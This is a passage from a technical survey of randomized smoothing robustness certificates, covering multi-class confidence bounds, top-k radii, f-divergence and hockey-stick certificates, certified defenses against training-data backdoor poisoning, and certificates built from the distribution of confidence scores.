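Let $\mu$ be the distribution of the score vector on noisy copies of $x$, and let $\mu_c$ be its distribution on the copies where class $c$ wins the vote. We start from the arrangement of half-spaces and slab above and choose a direction perpendicular to the perturbation. A noisy copy's position along this direction is independent of its position along the perturbation, so we can use it as a source of randomness. Inside the region of class $c$, we make the network's output a function of the perpendicular position alone, chosen so that the outputs there have distribution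 $\mu_c$.

This network has exactly the measured distribution $\mu$, but its votes still form the worst-case arrangement, so a perturbation just longer than $R$ changes its smoothed prediction. A certificate based only on $\mu$ must also hold for this network, so it cannot exceed the two-class radius. The distribution $\mu$ gives the frequency of each output but not where in input space it occurs, and the effect of a shift depends on that location.

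Cohen and colleagues state that, for votes, the provably safe perturbations form exactly a Euclidean ball if nothing is known about the base classifier except the distribution of the class it returns under the noise. The construction above extends this result to scores.

The limit applies to outputs considered without the noise that produced them. Certification can also use the noise vector added in each query. Pairing outputs with these vectors gives statistics such as the gradient in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, which can rule out the flat boundary. The argument also does not cover score-smoothed classifiers, because their predictions depend on the size of the scores as well as on which class scores highest.

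*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) gets around the limit in another way, by assuming that the base network is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its outputs change at no more than a fixed rate as the input moves. This assumption restricts where different outputs can occur relative to each other, which no output distribution does. But the method can no longer treat the network as a black box, because the rate has to come from knowledge of the network.

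### Bounding the runner-up from samples

The finite-sample version needs a lower bound on $p_A$ and an upper bound on $p_B$ that hold together with probability at least $1-\alpha$, even though the runner-up class is unknown. Cohen and colleagues remark that doing this correctly "requires some care", and their procedure avoids it by setting the upper bound on $p_B$ to $1-\underline{p_A}$, which adds no failure probability. They considered the looser bound acceptable because the votes that miss the top class usually go mostly to a single runner-up, which makes $1-p_A$ close to $p_B$. Later work often keeps the shortcut. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) states the two-class theorem and then certifies with $1-\underline{p_A}$.

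The most common alternative bounds every class separately. With $c$ classes, the Bonferroni correction sets the failure probability of each Clopper-Pearson bound to $\alpha/c$. The probability that at least one bound fails is then at most $\alpha$, even though the vote counts depend on each other. The upper bound for a class with $n_i$ of the $n$ votes is the $(1-\alpha/c)$-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters $n_i+1$ and $n-n_i$.

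Statisticians have also developed confidence intervals for all the proportions of a multinomial distribution at once. Jia and colleagues considered and rejected two of these methods. Goodman's 1965 method relies on a chi-square approximation that requires an expected count of at least five for every class, but many of the 1,000 ImageNet classes get almost no votes. With the method of Sison and Glaz, the true confidence can be slightly lower than the stated confidence. Even so, Cullen and colleagues cite Goodman for the confidence bounds in the two-class radius.

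Delattre and colleagues reduce the number of bounds with a class partitioning method:

1. Draw a first batch of votes and identify the most frequent class and the second most frequent class.
2. Merge all remaining classes into one group. If the group has more votes than the second class, take classes out of it and treat them individually, until the group is no longer the larger one.
3. Draw a fresh batch, and compute a lower bound for the top class and an upper bound for each rival class or group.

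With $c^*$ bounds in total, each has an allowed failure probability of $\alpha/c^*$ instead of $\alpha/c$. Merging classes is safe because a group's probability is at least that of any class in it.

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, by Václav Voráček, uses only two bounds, one for the top class and one for the most frequent other class. Delattre and colleagues object that this invalidates the Bonferroni correction, and they give a counterexample based on a multinomial distribution.

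Allotting $\alpha/2$ to the top class and $\alpha/2$ to the runner-up is enough for the certificate, even though it does not make the intervals for all classes hold at once. Suppose that separate votes have already fixed the top class, as in the procedure of Cohen and colleagues. The true runner-up then does not depend on the new votes, so its upper bound falls below its probability $p_B$ with probability at most $\alpha/2$. The most frequent other class has at least as many votes as the true runner-up, so its upper bound is at least as high and also covers $p_B$ whenever the runner-up's bound does. Adding the $\alpha/2$ for the top class gives a total failure probability of at most $\alpha$, however many classes there are.

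This reasoning fails if the same votes also choose the top class, because the lower bound then has to hold for whichever class wins. The $\alpha/c$ procedure that Delattre and colleagues describe chooses the top class this way. Their partitioning method uses a separate batch, so two bounds should be enough there as well.

The choice matters mainly when votes are few. Take 1,000 classes and $\alpha = 0.001$, and suppose that 40% of the votes go to the top class and 5% to each of twelve others. The exact radius is $0.70\sigma$, and the finite-sample radii are as follows:

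| Failure probability per bound | 1,000 votes | 100,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha/1000$ (one bound per class) | $0.45\sigma$ | $0.67\sigma$ |
| $\alpha/13$ (approximately, with class partitioning) | $0.50\sigma$ | $0.68\sigma$ |
| $\alpha/2$ (top class and most frequent rival) | $0.52\sigma$ | $0.68\sigma$ |

The standard certificate abstains in every one of these cases.

*Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) uses a more cautious procedure, which first tests whether a small batch of votes identifies the runner-up with confidence. If it does, the procedure bounds $p_A$ and $p_B$ from 100,000 fresh votes. Otherwise, it uses the one-against-the-rest radius. By the argument above, the bound does not depend on identifying the runner-up, so the guarantee does not require the test.

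### How much of the gain survives

Most of the gain remains when both classes have enough votes. If 99,000 of 100,000 votes go to the top class and 100 go to the next most frequent class, the two-class radius is $2.64\sigma$, compared with $2.29\sigma$ for the standard certificate. The gain is $0.35\sigma$, compared with $0.38\sigma$ when both probabilities are known exactly.

When all 100,000 votes go to one class, another class could still have a probability of about 0.00008, so the bound on $p_B$ is no better than $1-\underline{p_A}$. Splitting $\alpha$ in two then lowers the radius from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.79\sigma$, and dividing $\alpha$ among 1,000 classes lowers the radius to $3.64\sigma$. The two-class certificate therefore cannot raise the maximum radius that the sample size allows.

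On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 1$, Voráček found that the average certified radius rose from 0.50 with the standard certificate to 0.61 with the two-class one, an increase of 22%. How he divided $\alpha$ between the two bounds made no significant difference. The gain is large for a statistic that takes no extra queries, but the noise level favors it. Strong noise spreads the votes over more classes, and Delattre and colleagues likewise expect the two-class radius to help most when $\sigma$ is large. At low noise, one class tends to get nearly all the votes, which leaves less room for improvement.

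Delattre and colleagues report that their class partitioning method improves certified accuracy and efficiency, and they consider it most needed when there are many classes and few samples. They add that loose confidence intervals do not fully explain the gap between certified and observed robustness.

Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, compared the two certificates on discrete data such as graphs, using one bound per class. The two-class certificate was better in most of their experiments. It can be better only when $\underline{p_A}$ and the upper bound on $p_B$ sum to less than 1, and it is sometimes worse because the Bonferroni correction lowers $\underline{p_A}$.

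### Top-k predictions

The probabilities of other classes do matter if the classifier returns the $k$ most likely classes and the guarantee is that a given class $l$ stays among them. To remove $l$, an attacker has to raise the probabilities of $k$ other classes above that of $l$ at the same time. These classes have to share the region that gains the most probability from the shift.

Jia and colleagues turn this into a tight radius. Take the $k$ most likely rivals, and let $p_{S_t}$ be the total probability of the $t$ least likely among them. After a shift of length $r$, these $t$ classes together have probability at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_{S_t}) + r/\sigma)$, so the weakest has at most one $t$-th of that. Class $l$ is safe if its own lower bound is higher for at least one $t$. The certified radius $R_l$ therefore solves

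$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_l) - \frac{R_l}{\sigma}\right) = \min_{1\le t\le k}\; \frac{1}{t}\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_{S_t}) + \frac{R_l}{\sigma}\right).$$

For $k = 1$ this gives the two-class radius. For larger $k$ there is generally no closed formula, and the paper finds the solution by binary search.

Consider two inputs on which the top class has probability 0.4 and the runner-up 0.3. The remaining 0.3 belongs to a single class on the first input and is split evenly among six classes on the second. The radius for an ordinary prediction is $0.14\sigma$ on both. The radius within which the top class stays among the first two is $0.18\sigma$ on the first input and $0.70\sigma$ on the second, where the attacker has to raise the probability of a class that starts at 0.05.

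On ImageNet at $\sigma = 0.5$ and radius 0.5, Jia and colleagues certified the correct class as the top prediction for 46.6% of images, among the top three for 57.8% and among the top five for 62.8%. Much of this increase reflects the weaker guarantee. Their comparison of estimation methods for top-3 predictions better isolates the value of the extra probabilities. Bounding every class separately gave higher certified accuracy at small radii, while the one-against-the-rest bound did better at large radii, where $p_l$ is high and $1-\underline{p_l}$ is a good bound on the probability of every other class.

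## Certificates from f-divergences

The duals so far use the ratio of shifted to original density at every point. An f-divergence summarizes this ratio in one number, and the certificate covers every distribution for which that number is small enough. This makes complicated noise easier to handle, but it can shrink the radius because the certificate also covers many distributions that are not shifted copies of the noise.

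### Measuring how far the noise moves

Let $p$ be the density of the smoothing distribution $P$ around $x$, and let $\nu$ be another distribution on the same space. Choose a convex function $\phi$ with $\phi(1)=0$. The f-divergence from $P$ to $\nu$ is

$$D_\phi(\nu\|P) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\left[\phi\!\left(\frac{\nu(z)}{p(z)}\right)\right].$$

(Most authors write $f$ for this function, hence the name, but $f$ is already the base classifier.) The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions are equal. Different choices of $\phi$ penalize large and small ratios differently. For Gaussian noise shifted by $s$ standard deviations, so that $s = \|\delta\|/\sigma$, three families have closed forms:

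| Divergence | $\phi(u)$ | Value for a Gaussian shift |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) | $u\ln u$ | $s^2/2$ |
| Hellinger of order $\alpha$ | $\dfrac{u^\alpha-1}{\alpha-1}$ | $\dfrac{e^{\alpha(\alpha-1)s^2/2}-1}{\alpha-1}$ |
| Hockey-stick of order $\beta$ | $(u-\beta)_+-(1-\beta)_+$ | $\Phi\!\left(\frac s2-\frac{\ln\beta}{s}\right)-\beta\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac s2-\frac{\ln\beta}{s}\right)-(1-\beta)_+$ |

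The Rényi divergence is an increasing function of the Hellinger divergence of the same order, so a bound on one gives a bound on the other. For a Gaussian shift, the Rényi divergence is $\alpha s^2/2$, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes the KL divergence. When $\beta\ge 1$, the hockey-stick divergence is the largest amount by which an event's probability under $\nu$ can exceed $\beta$ times its probability under $P$. At $\beta=1$ it is the total variation distance.

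All f-divergences obey the data-processing inequality, which states that passing two distributions through the same function cannot increase the divergence between them. So if the noise distribution shifts only slightly, the distribution of classes that $f$ returns can shift only slightly too.

### The relaxation and its dual

Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, turned this into a general certification method. To compare the top class with one rival, let $\psi(z)$ be $+1$ where the base classifier returns the top class, $-1$ where it returns the rival, and 0 elsewhere. The average of $\psi$ under a distribution $\nu$ is the top class's lead over the rival. The certifier has to show that this lead is never negative when $\nu$ is the noise distribution around a perturbed input.

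The relaxation replaces the set of shifted noise distributions with the set of all distributions $\nu$ that satisfy $D_\phi(\nu\|P)\le\tau$, where $\tau$ is the largest divergence that any allowed perturbation can cause. This larger set contains every shifted distribution, so a guarantee for the whole set holds for every allowed perturbation. The larger set is also convex, unlike the set of shifted Gaussians.

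Describe $\nu$ by its weight $w(z)=\nu(z)/p(z)$ relative to the original noise. The lowest possible lead is

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\;\mathbb{E}_P[w\,\psi]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_P[\phi(w)]\le\tau,\quad \mathbb{E}_P[w]=1.$$

In the earlier dual, the certifier knew the shifted distribution and searched for the worst classifier. Here the output $\psi$ is given, and the search is for the worst distribution. With a multiplier $\lambda$ for the first constraint and $\kappa$ for the second, the dual is

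$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0,\;\kappa}\;\Big\{\kappa-\lambda\tau-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\phi_\lambda^*(\kappa-\psi(z))\big]\Big\},\qquad \phi_\lambda^*(u)=\max_{v\ge 0}\,\big(uv-\lambda\phi(v)\big).$$

The multiplier $\kappa$ forces the weights to average to 1, so the attacker cannot reduce the lead by discarding probability. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of divergence, and $\lambda\tau$ is the penalty for using the attacker's whole budget. Inside the expectation, the attacker chooses at each point the weight $v$ that best balances a lower lead against the penalty for moving away from the original noise. The value of that choice is $\phi_\lambda^*$, the convex conjugate of $\lambda\phi$.

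The dual has two scalar variables, regardless of the number of pixels in the image. Each further divergence constraint adds a multiplier $\lambda$. As in the earlier dual, suboptimal multipliers still give a valid bound. The dual depends on the base classifier only through an average under the original noise, which the certifier can estimate from queries.

### Two levels of information

In the information-limited setting, the certifier has only a lower bound on $p_A$ and an upper bound on $p_B$. Since $\psi$ takes three values, the expectation becomes

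$$p_A\,\phi_\lambda^*(\kappa-1)+p_B\,\phi_\lambda^*(\kappa+1)+(1-p_A-p_B)\,\phi_\lambda^*(\kappa).$$

An equivalent problem has only three unknowns, the probabilities $\zeta_A$, $\zeta_B$ and $\zeta_C$ of the top class, the runner-up and all other classes together after the shift. The certifier minimizes $\zeta_A-\zeta_B$ subject to the divergence of these probabilities from the measured ones being at most $\tau$. This condition is necessary by the data-processing inequality. It is also sufficient, because reweighting each of the three regions by a constant produces any $\zeta$ that satisfies it.

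In the full-information setting, $\psi$ can be any bounded real-valued output, such as the difference between two confidence scores. The expectation then depends on the whole distribution of $\psi$ under the noise.

For votes, the two settings are equivalent once $p_A$ and $p_B$ are known, because these probabilities determine the distribution of $\psi$. Full information can therefore help only score-smoothed classifiers. It does not include where each output occurs, so it does not improve the certificate for the interval classifier.

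### The price of the Kullback-Leibler divergence

The KL divergence makes the dual short enough to solve by hand. Its conjugate is $\phi_\lambda^*(u)=\lambda e^{u/\lambda-1}$. Setting the derivative in $\kappa$ to zero and writing $t=1/\lambda$ reduces the certification condition to

$$\tau\le-\ln\,\min_{t>0}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[e^{-t\psi(z)}\big].$$

This holds in both settings. With votes, the expectation is $p_Ae^{-t}+p_Be^{t}+1-p_A-p_B$, and it is smallest at $t=\tfrac12\ln(p_A/p_B)$. The condition becomes

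$$\tau\le-\ln\!\big(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\big).$$

*CRFL* (2021), which applies smoothing to federated learning, derives the same formula for noise on a model's parameters.

For Gaussian noise, $\tau=\|\delta\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Using $p_A$ alone means setting $p_B=1-p_A$, which gives the radius

$$R_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sigma\sqrt{-\ln\big(4p_A(1-p_A)\big)}.$$

At $p_A=0.99$ this is $1.80\sigma$, while the standard certificate gives $2.33\sigma$ from the same measurement.

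The KL certificate loses $0.53\sigma$ because it also guards against distributions that no perturbation can produce. At the edge of the certificate, the worst distribution roughly halves the density wherever $f$ returns the top class and multiplies it by 50 everywhere else. This brings the top class down to 50%, at a KL divergence of 1.61. A Gaussian shift of $1.80\sigma$ has the same divergence but takes less probability from the top class, leaving it with at least 70%.

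### Choosing a divergence

This way of certifying is older than the general framework. In 2019, Bai Li and co-authors used the Rényi divergence to bound how far apart two lists of class probabilities must be if their top classes differ. If the noise distributions are closer than that bound, the data-processing inequality rules out a change of prediction. Hayes (2020), in *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees*, repeated the calculation for five other divergences and compared the resulting radii.

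For two classes and Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the radii are:

| Method | $p_A=0.6$ | $p_A=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy (Lecuyer and colleagues) | $0.06\sigma$ | $0.55\sigma$ |
| Total variation | $0.25\sigma$ | $1.32\sigma$ |
| Squared Hellinger | $0.20\sigma$ | $1.43\sigma$ |
| Kullback-Leibler | $0.20\sigma$ | $1.80\sigma$ |
| Chi-squared (Hellinger of order 2) | $0.20\sigma$ | $1.80\sigma$ |
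| Rényi, best order | $0.20\sigma$ | $1.91\sigma$ |
| Hockey-stick, all orders | $0.25\sigma$ | $2.33\sigma$ |

Hayes observes that the total variation bound is nearly tight when $p_A$ is close to 1/2 but becomes looser as $p_A$ rises. The Rényi bound is tighter at high $p_A$ because the certifier can choose its order. At $p_A=0.99$ the best order is about 1.4, but the certified radius is still nearly a fifth smaller than the standard one.

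His ranking differs from the table only in placing KL below chi-squared, and also below squared Hellinger for $p_A$ up to 0.998. His KL formula, which gives $1.27\sigma$ at $p_A=0.99$, is for Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2/2$, whereas the other rows of his comparison use variance $\sigma^2$. With the same noise throughout, the KL and chi-squared radii are identical for two classes.

Hayes uses the KL divergence mainly because it has a formula for generalized Gaussian noise, a wider family that includes Laplace noise and lets him certify other measures of perturbation size. The resulting certificates are looser. For Laplace noise of scale $b$ and $p_A=0.99$, his $\ell_1$ radius is $1.61b$, compared with $2.30b$ from the bound of Lecuyer and colleagues and $3.91b$ from the tight bound. He also finds that for $\ell_p$ perturbations the certified radius vanishes as $p$ increases.

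### Why hockey-stick divergences lose nothing

The hockey-stick family recovers the standard radius because it contains the same information as the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Let $H_\beta$ be the largest value of $\nu(A)-\beta P(A)$ over all events $A$ and all allowed shifts. For $\beta\ge1$ this is the hockey-stick divergence, and for $\beta<1$ it exceeds that divergence by $1-\beta$. An event with probability $p$ under the original noise then has probability at most $\beta p+H_\beta$ after the shift.

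This inequality holds for every $\beta$, so the certifier can use the $\beta$ that gives the lowest bound. The order $\beta$ is the multiplier $\lambda$ of the one-measurement dual, and its best value at $p_A=0.99$ was about 15. For a shift of $2.33\sigma$, $H_{15}=0.35$, so the total probability of the other classes can rise from 0.01 to at most $15\times0.01+0.35=0.50$. The standard certificate ends at this shift too.

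For Gaussian noise, the highest possible probability after the shift is exactly $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)+s)$, where $p$ is the probability before it. Plotted against $p$, this is a concave curve, and each order $\beta$ gives a straight line of slope $\beta$ that touches it from above. Each line is exact at one value of $p$ and loose elsewhere, but together the lines reproduce the curve. The hockey-stick profile is the full set of divergence values, one for every order.

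With $p_B$ as a second measurement, the certifier uses two lines, one at $1-p_A$ and one at $p_B$. The bound on the lead is

$$\max_{\beta,\beta'\ge0}\;\Big\{1-\beta(1-p_A)-H_\beta-\beta'p_B-H_{\beta'}\Big\}.$$

Dvijotham and colleagues proved that constraints on the hockey-stick divergence at the two best orders make the information-limited certificate tight. These orders depend on $p_A$ and $p_B$, so a certifier needs the divergence at every order to handle any input. For Gaussian noise, adding a KL or Rényi constraint would not help, because every f-divergence is a weighted combination of hockey-stick divergences.

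### What full information adds

Consider a score-smoothed classifier with two classes. The top class's score is 0.9 on 90% of the noisy copies and 0.4 on the other 10%, so its mean is 0.85. The output $\psi$, the difference between the two scores, is 0.8 or $-0.2$. The exact radii depend on both the statistic and the divergence:

| Statistic | Kullback-Leibler | Hockey-stick, all orders |
|---|---|---|
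| Mean score | $0.82\sigma$ | $1.04\sigma$ |
| Distribution of scores | $1.65\sigma$ | $2.12\sigma$ |

Here the added statistic matters more than the choice of divergence. The mean alone leaves open the possibility that the network scores 1 on most copies and 0 on the rest. The distribution shows that the score never falls below 0.4, so an attacker has to move much more probability to the low-scoring copies to change the prediction. (Bounds that use the cumulative distribution function of the scores reach the right-hand column more directly.)

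Sampling removes part of the gain. If $t$ is chosen in advance or from a separate batch, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard confidence bound for averages of bounded quantities, applies to the sample mean of $e^{-t\psi}$, which lies between $e^{-t}$ and $e^{t}$. When the samples match the true proportions and $\alpha=0.001$, the KL radius is $1.43\sigma$ with 100,000 samples and $1.24\sigma$ with 10,000. The confidence margin grows with $t$, so the best $t$ is smaller with finite samples than with exact probabilities. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the mean of 100,000 scores gives the standard certificate a radius of $1.01\sigma$.

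An extreme case is a network that returns 0.8 on every noisy copy. The exact full-information radius is infinite, because shifting Gaussian noise cannot produce an output that never occurs under the original noise. However, 100,000 samples can only establish that at most about 0.007% of copies score differently. If those copies have the worst possible score, the KL radius is $2.42\sigma$. The standard certificate, using only the mean score, gives $0.84\sigma$.

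Dvijotham and colleagues' experiments covered several image classification tasks, an audio task and several kinds of perturbation. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* claims improvements "in terms of computation time or certified robustness". When the noise is Gaussian, the perturbations are Euclidean and only votes are used, the information-limited certificate can at best equal the two-class radius, so a larger radius would have to come from score information. For other noise or perturbations, a framework that accepts any smoothing distribution can provide certificates where earlier work had none, or compute them faster, without requiring new measurements.

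### Noise on models and training data

Later work has mostly applied f-divergence certificates to new settings. In federated learning, many clients train one model together, and a malicious client can plant a backdoor, a pattern that triggers a wrong prediction when it appears in an input. *CRFL* adds Gaussian noise to the model's parameters, classifies by a vote over noisy models, and bounds the KL divergence between the models trained with and without the attack. This divergence cannot grow in later rounds of clean training, and each round multiplies the bound on it by $2\Phi(\rho/\sigma)-1$, where $\rho$ is the limit on the length of the parameter vector. In the paper's default setup, $\rho$ is above 2 and the training noise is 0.01, so the factor is practically 1 and later rounds do not improve the guarantee. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority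 Vote Classifier* (2025) applies the same duality to noise on weights and inputs together.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, by Evan Rose and Alina Oprea, extends the approach to an attacker who alters both training examples and the test input. The defense trains thousands of models, each on a random bag of $k$ examples drawn with replacement from the $n$ training examples. It adds noise to the features of the examples in each bag, and possibly to their labels. The models then vote on the test input.

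The smoothing distribution is now a mixture with one component for each possible bag, or $n^k$ components. The Neyman-Pearson lemma needs the ratio of two such mixtures at every point, which is intractable in general. An f-divergence certificate needs only an upper bound on the divergence, and one can assemble this from simple parts:

1. Pair each bag from the clean training set with the bag that has the same example numbers in the poisoned set. The divergence between the mixtures is at most the average divergence over these pairs.
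2. Group the bags by the number $j$ of poisoned examples they contain. This leaves $k+1$ groups.
3. Bound the divergence within each group. With Gaussian noise and examples altered by at most $\epsilon$ in Euclidean length, it is the divergence for a single Gaussian shifted by $\epsilon\sqrt{j}$.

If the attacker alters $m$ training examples, the result is

$$\tau_\phi=\sum_{j=0}^{k}\Pr\big[\mathrm{Binomial}(k,\,m/n)=j\big]\;\delta_\phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt j}{\sigma}\right),$$

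where $\delta_\phi(s)$ is the divergence for a Gaussian shift of $s$ standard deviations. To include a change of length $\epsilon_{\mathrm{te}}$ to the test input, one replaces $\epsilon\sqrt j$ with $\sqrt{\epsilon^2j+\epsilon_{\mathrm{te}}^2}$.

If an attacker alters 300 of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a bag of 100 images contains at least one altered image with probability 0.39. Without feature noise, this probability is the total variation distance. It bounds the change in each class's probability, so the prediction is safe if $p_A-p_B$ exceeds 0.79. If the attacker can move each image by at most 1 and the noise has $\sigma=0.5$, the formula gives a total variation distance of 0.28, and a lead of 0.57 is enough. But the noise also makes the models less accurate, which tends to reduce the lead.

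In the experiments, the certificates clearly improved on plain bagging only when the alterations were small. On MNIST at $\sigma=0.5$, they were substantially better at $\epsilon=1$ but only slightly better at $\epsilon=2$. Label noise helped only on tasks with two classes. The method compared more favorably with RAB, an earlier defense that adds Gaussian noise to the whole training set without subsampling. When distinguishing ones from sevens under a backdoor attack, RAB certified essentially nothing once more than 0.5% of the training set was poisoned, while Rose and Oprea's method kept certified accuracy above 45% with 2% poisoned.

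These gains are in generality or come from a better smoothing distribution. The certificate uses only bounds on $p_A$ and $p_B$, and the votes take a lot of compute because each one requires a trained model. Rose and Oprea train 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. They also divide $\alpha=0.001$ among all classes and all 10,000 test images, so even 1,000 unanimous votes give a lower bound on $p_A$ of only about 0.98.

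### Where slack enters

Rose and Oprea trace the looseness of their certificate to two steps. One is the relaxation, which replaces the set of distributions an attacker can cause with the set of all distributions that satisfy the divergence bounds. This step adds no looseness in the information-limited setting when the exact hockey-stick profile is given.

The other is the average over pairs of bags, which can overstate the divergence between the mixtures. Consider a training set of two examples and bags of size one. If the attacker swaps the two examples, every pair of corresponding bags differs, but the distribution of bags is unchanged, so the true divergence is zero.

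Rose and Oprea show that the excess equals the divergence that would be added by releasing the bag's example numbers along with the noisy data. There is no excess when the data already reveal these numbers. Plain bagging meets this condition if all clean and altered records are distinct, because the bag itself shows which examples it contains. The hockey-stick divergence is then $\min(1,\beta)$ times the probability of drawing an altered example, so total variation determines the whole profile. The certificate reduces to an earlier tight one for bagging, which requires $p_A-p_B$ to exceed twice the probability of drawing an altered example.

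With feature noise, the learner usually cannot tell exactly which examples it received, so the bound, which treats the example numbers as known, can be loose. The framework still reproduces the certificates of BagFlip, an earlier defense that combines bagging with random flips of features and labels, because BagFlip's calculation makes the same assumption. BagFlip's learners never use the example numbers, so they may be more robust than either certificate shows. The framework's preparation is faster. If an attacker can change up to $\epsilon$ of an example's $d$ features, the work grows as $k^2\epsilon^2$, compared with $d^3+k^2d^2$ for BagFlip.

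## Certificates from the distribution of confidence scores

Full-information f-divergence bounds use the score distribution through a divergence between noise distributions. Kumar and colleagues use it more directly, by dividing the score range at a series of thresholds and applying the Neyman-Pearson lemma at each. Their certificate applies to score-smoothed classifiers, because the score distribution cannot increase the certified radius of a classifier that votes over predicted labels. It also bounds how far the mean score can fall, which a label certificate does not.

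### One Neyman-Pearson argument per threshold

Let $h(z)$ be the top class's score on the noisy copy $z$, and let $\hat h(x)$ be its mean over the noise. The baseline certificate uses this mean in place of $p_A$ in the standard certificate. It guarantees that the mean score is still at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\hat h(x)) - R/\sigma)$ after any perturbation of length $R$.

To use the distribution, choose thresholds $0 < s_1 \le \dots \le s_n < 1$ and let $p_j$ be the probability that a noisy copy scores at least $s_j$. These probabilities carry the same information as the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the scores at the thresholds. For every perturbation $\delta$ of length at most $R$, Kumar and colleagues prove that

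$$\hat h(x+\delta)\;\ge\;\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-s_{j-1})\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_j)-\frac{R}{\sigma}\right),\qquad s_0=0.$$

The proof has two steps:

1. Round every score down to the nearest threshold. A copy that reaches $s_3$ but not $s_4$ then contributes the first three differences $s_j-s_{j-1}$, which add up to $s_3$. The mean of the rounded scores is therefore the sum of each difference times the probability of reaching its threshold. Rounding down can only lower the mean, and this is as true around $x+\delta$ as around $x$.
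2. Treat "the score is at least $s_j$" as a yes-or-no answer, like a vote. The Neyman-Pearson lemma then gives the lowest probability this answer can have after the shift, which is the $\Phi$ term in the sum.

Using a separate worst case for each threshold does not make the sum too pessimistic, because a single network can realize all the worst cases at once. Each is a half-space perpendicular to $\delta$, and the half-space for a higher threshold lies inside the one for a lower threshold. A network whose score falls in steps along the direction of $\delta$, from $s_n$ down to 0, therefore attains every minimum together. With only one threshold, the score has a single step, at the flat boundary. As the thresholds get finer, the steps approach a slope on which the measured scores appear in decreasing order.

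Computing a certificate from the distribution of confidence scores is simpler than computing one with a second noise distribution, where the dual involves two density ratios. Every measurement comes from the same noise, so one ratio orders the points for all thresholds. The proof also works for non-Gaussian noise.

The bound falls steadily as $R$ grows, so a binary search finds the largest $R$ at which it still exceeds a chosen level $c$. The search reuses the measured probabilities, so it needs no further queries. Setting $c=1/2$ certifies the prediction, and setting it higher certifies a level of confidence.

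In the earlier two-class example, the top class scores 0.9 on 90% of the noisy copies and 0.4 on the rest. With thresholds at 0.4 and 0.9, the bound is $0.4+0.5\,\Phi(1.28-R/\sigma)$. It reaches 1/2 at $R=2.12\sigma$, the same radius as with the full hockey-stick profile. The bound also certifies that the mean score stays above 0.7 up to $1.03\sigma$, compared with $0.51\sigma$ from the mean alone.

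### The flat score and the DKW inequality

Kumar and colleagues motivate the method with a network that scores 0.55 on every noisy copy. The mean alone gives a radius of only $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(0.55)=0.126\sigma$, because a classifier with a flat boundary can have the same mean. The exact CDF rules out that classifier. The probability of scoring at least 0.55 is 1, and no shift of the input can reduce it, so the radius is infinite.

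In practice the certifier has to estimate the CDF. Kumar and colleagues use the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which covers the whole curve at once. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the empirical CDF of $m$ samples is nowhere further from the true CDF than

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m}}.$$

Because the bound holds at every threshold simultaneously, the certifier can choose any number of thresholds after looking at the samples. For 100,000 samples and $\alpha=0.001$, $\epsilon$ is about 0.0062. If all the samples score 0.55, the lower bound on the probability of reaching 0.55 is 0.9938. Assuming that the remaining copies score 0 gives a certified radius of about $1.17\sigma$.

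The DKW band is equally wide everywhere, although samples determine a probability near 0 or 1 much more precisely than one near 1/2. The excess width near 1 reduces the radius considerably here, because $\Phi^{-1}$ is steep there. If the certifier fixes the threshold in advance, or chooses it from a separate batch, each sample's score either reaches it or doesn't, so the Clopper-Pearson bound applies. This gives a lower bound of 0.99993 and a radius of about $2.48\sigma$. Dividing $\alpha$ among ten such thresholds would reduce the radius only to $2.40\sigma$.

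The vote-smoothed classifier built on the same network has a finite-sample radius of $3.81\sigma$ for its label. Both calculations assume that about 0.007% of the copies behave in the worst possible way, which is the largest share the samples allow. An attacker has to raise that share to 50% to overturn the vote, but only to 9.1% to bring the mean score below 1/2, because the other copies score only 0.55.

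The second example favors the score-smoothed classifier:

| Certificate | Flat score, exact | Flat score, 100,000 samples | 0.9 or 0.4, exact | 0.9 or 0.4, 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | $0.13\sigma$ | $0.11\sigma$ | $1.04\sigma$ | $1.01\sigma$ |
| Score CDF, DKW band | infinite | $1.17\sigma$ | $2.12\sigma$ | $1.63\sigma$ |
| Score CDF, thresholds fixed in advance | infinite | $2.48\sigma$ | $2.12\sigma$ | $2.00\sigma$ |
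| Vote | infinite | $3.81\sigma$ | $1.28\sigma$ | $1.26\sigma$ |

In the second example, the network is less confident when it is wrong. Averaging the scores gives the wrong answers less weight than counting votes does, so the prediction is harder to change. The improvement over voting comes from using a different smoothed classifier, and one has to choose between the two classifiers before seeing the input. Computing both certificates and keeping the larger would not be sound, because an attacked input could lead to the other choice.

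If only the label matters, the vote certificate is better for a network that votes almost unanimously but with modest scores. The score distribution is needed when the guarantee concerns the confidence itself, because a label radius of $3.81\sigma$ does not show that the network was only 55% confident.

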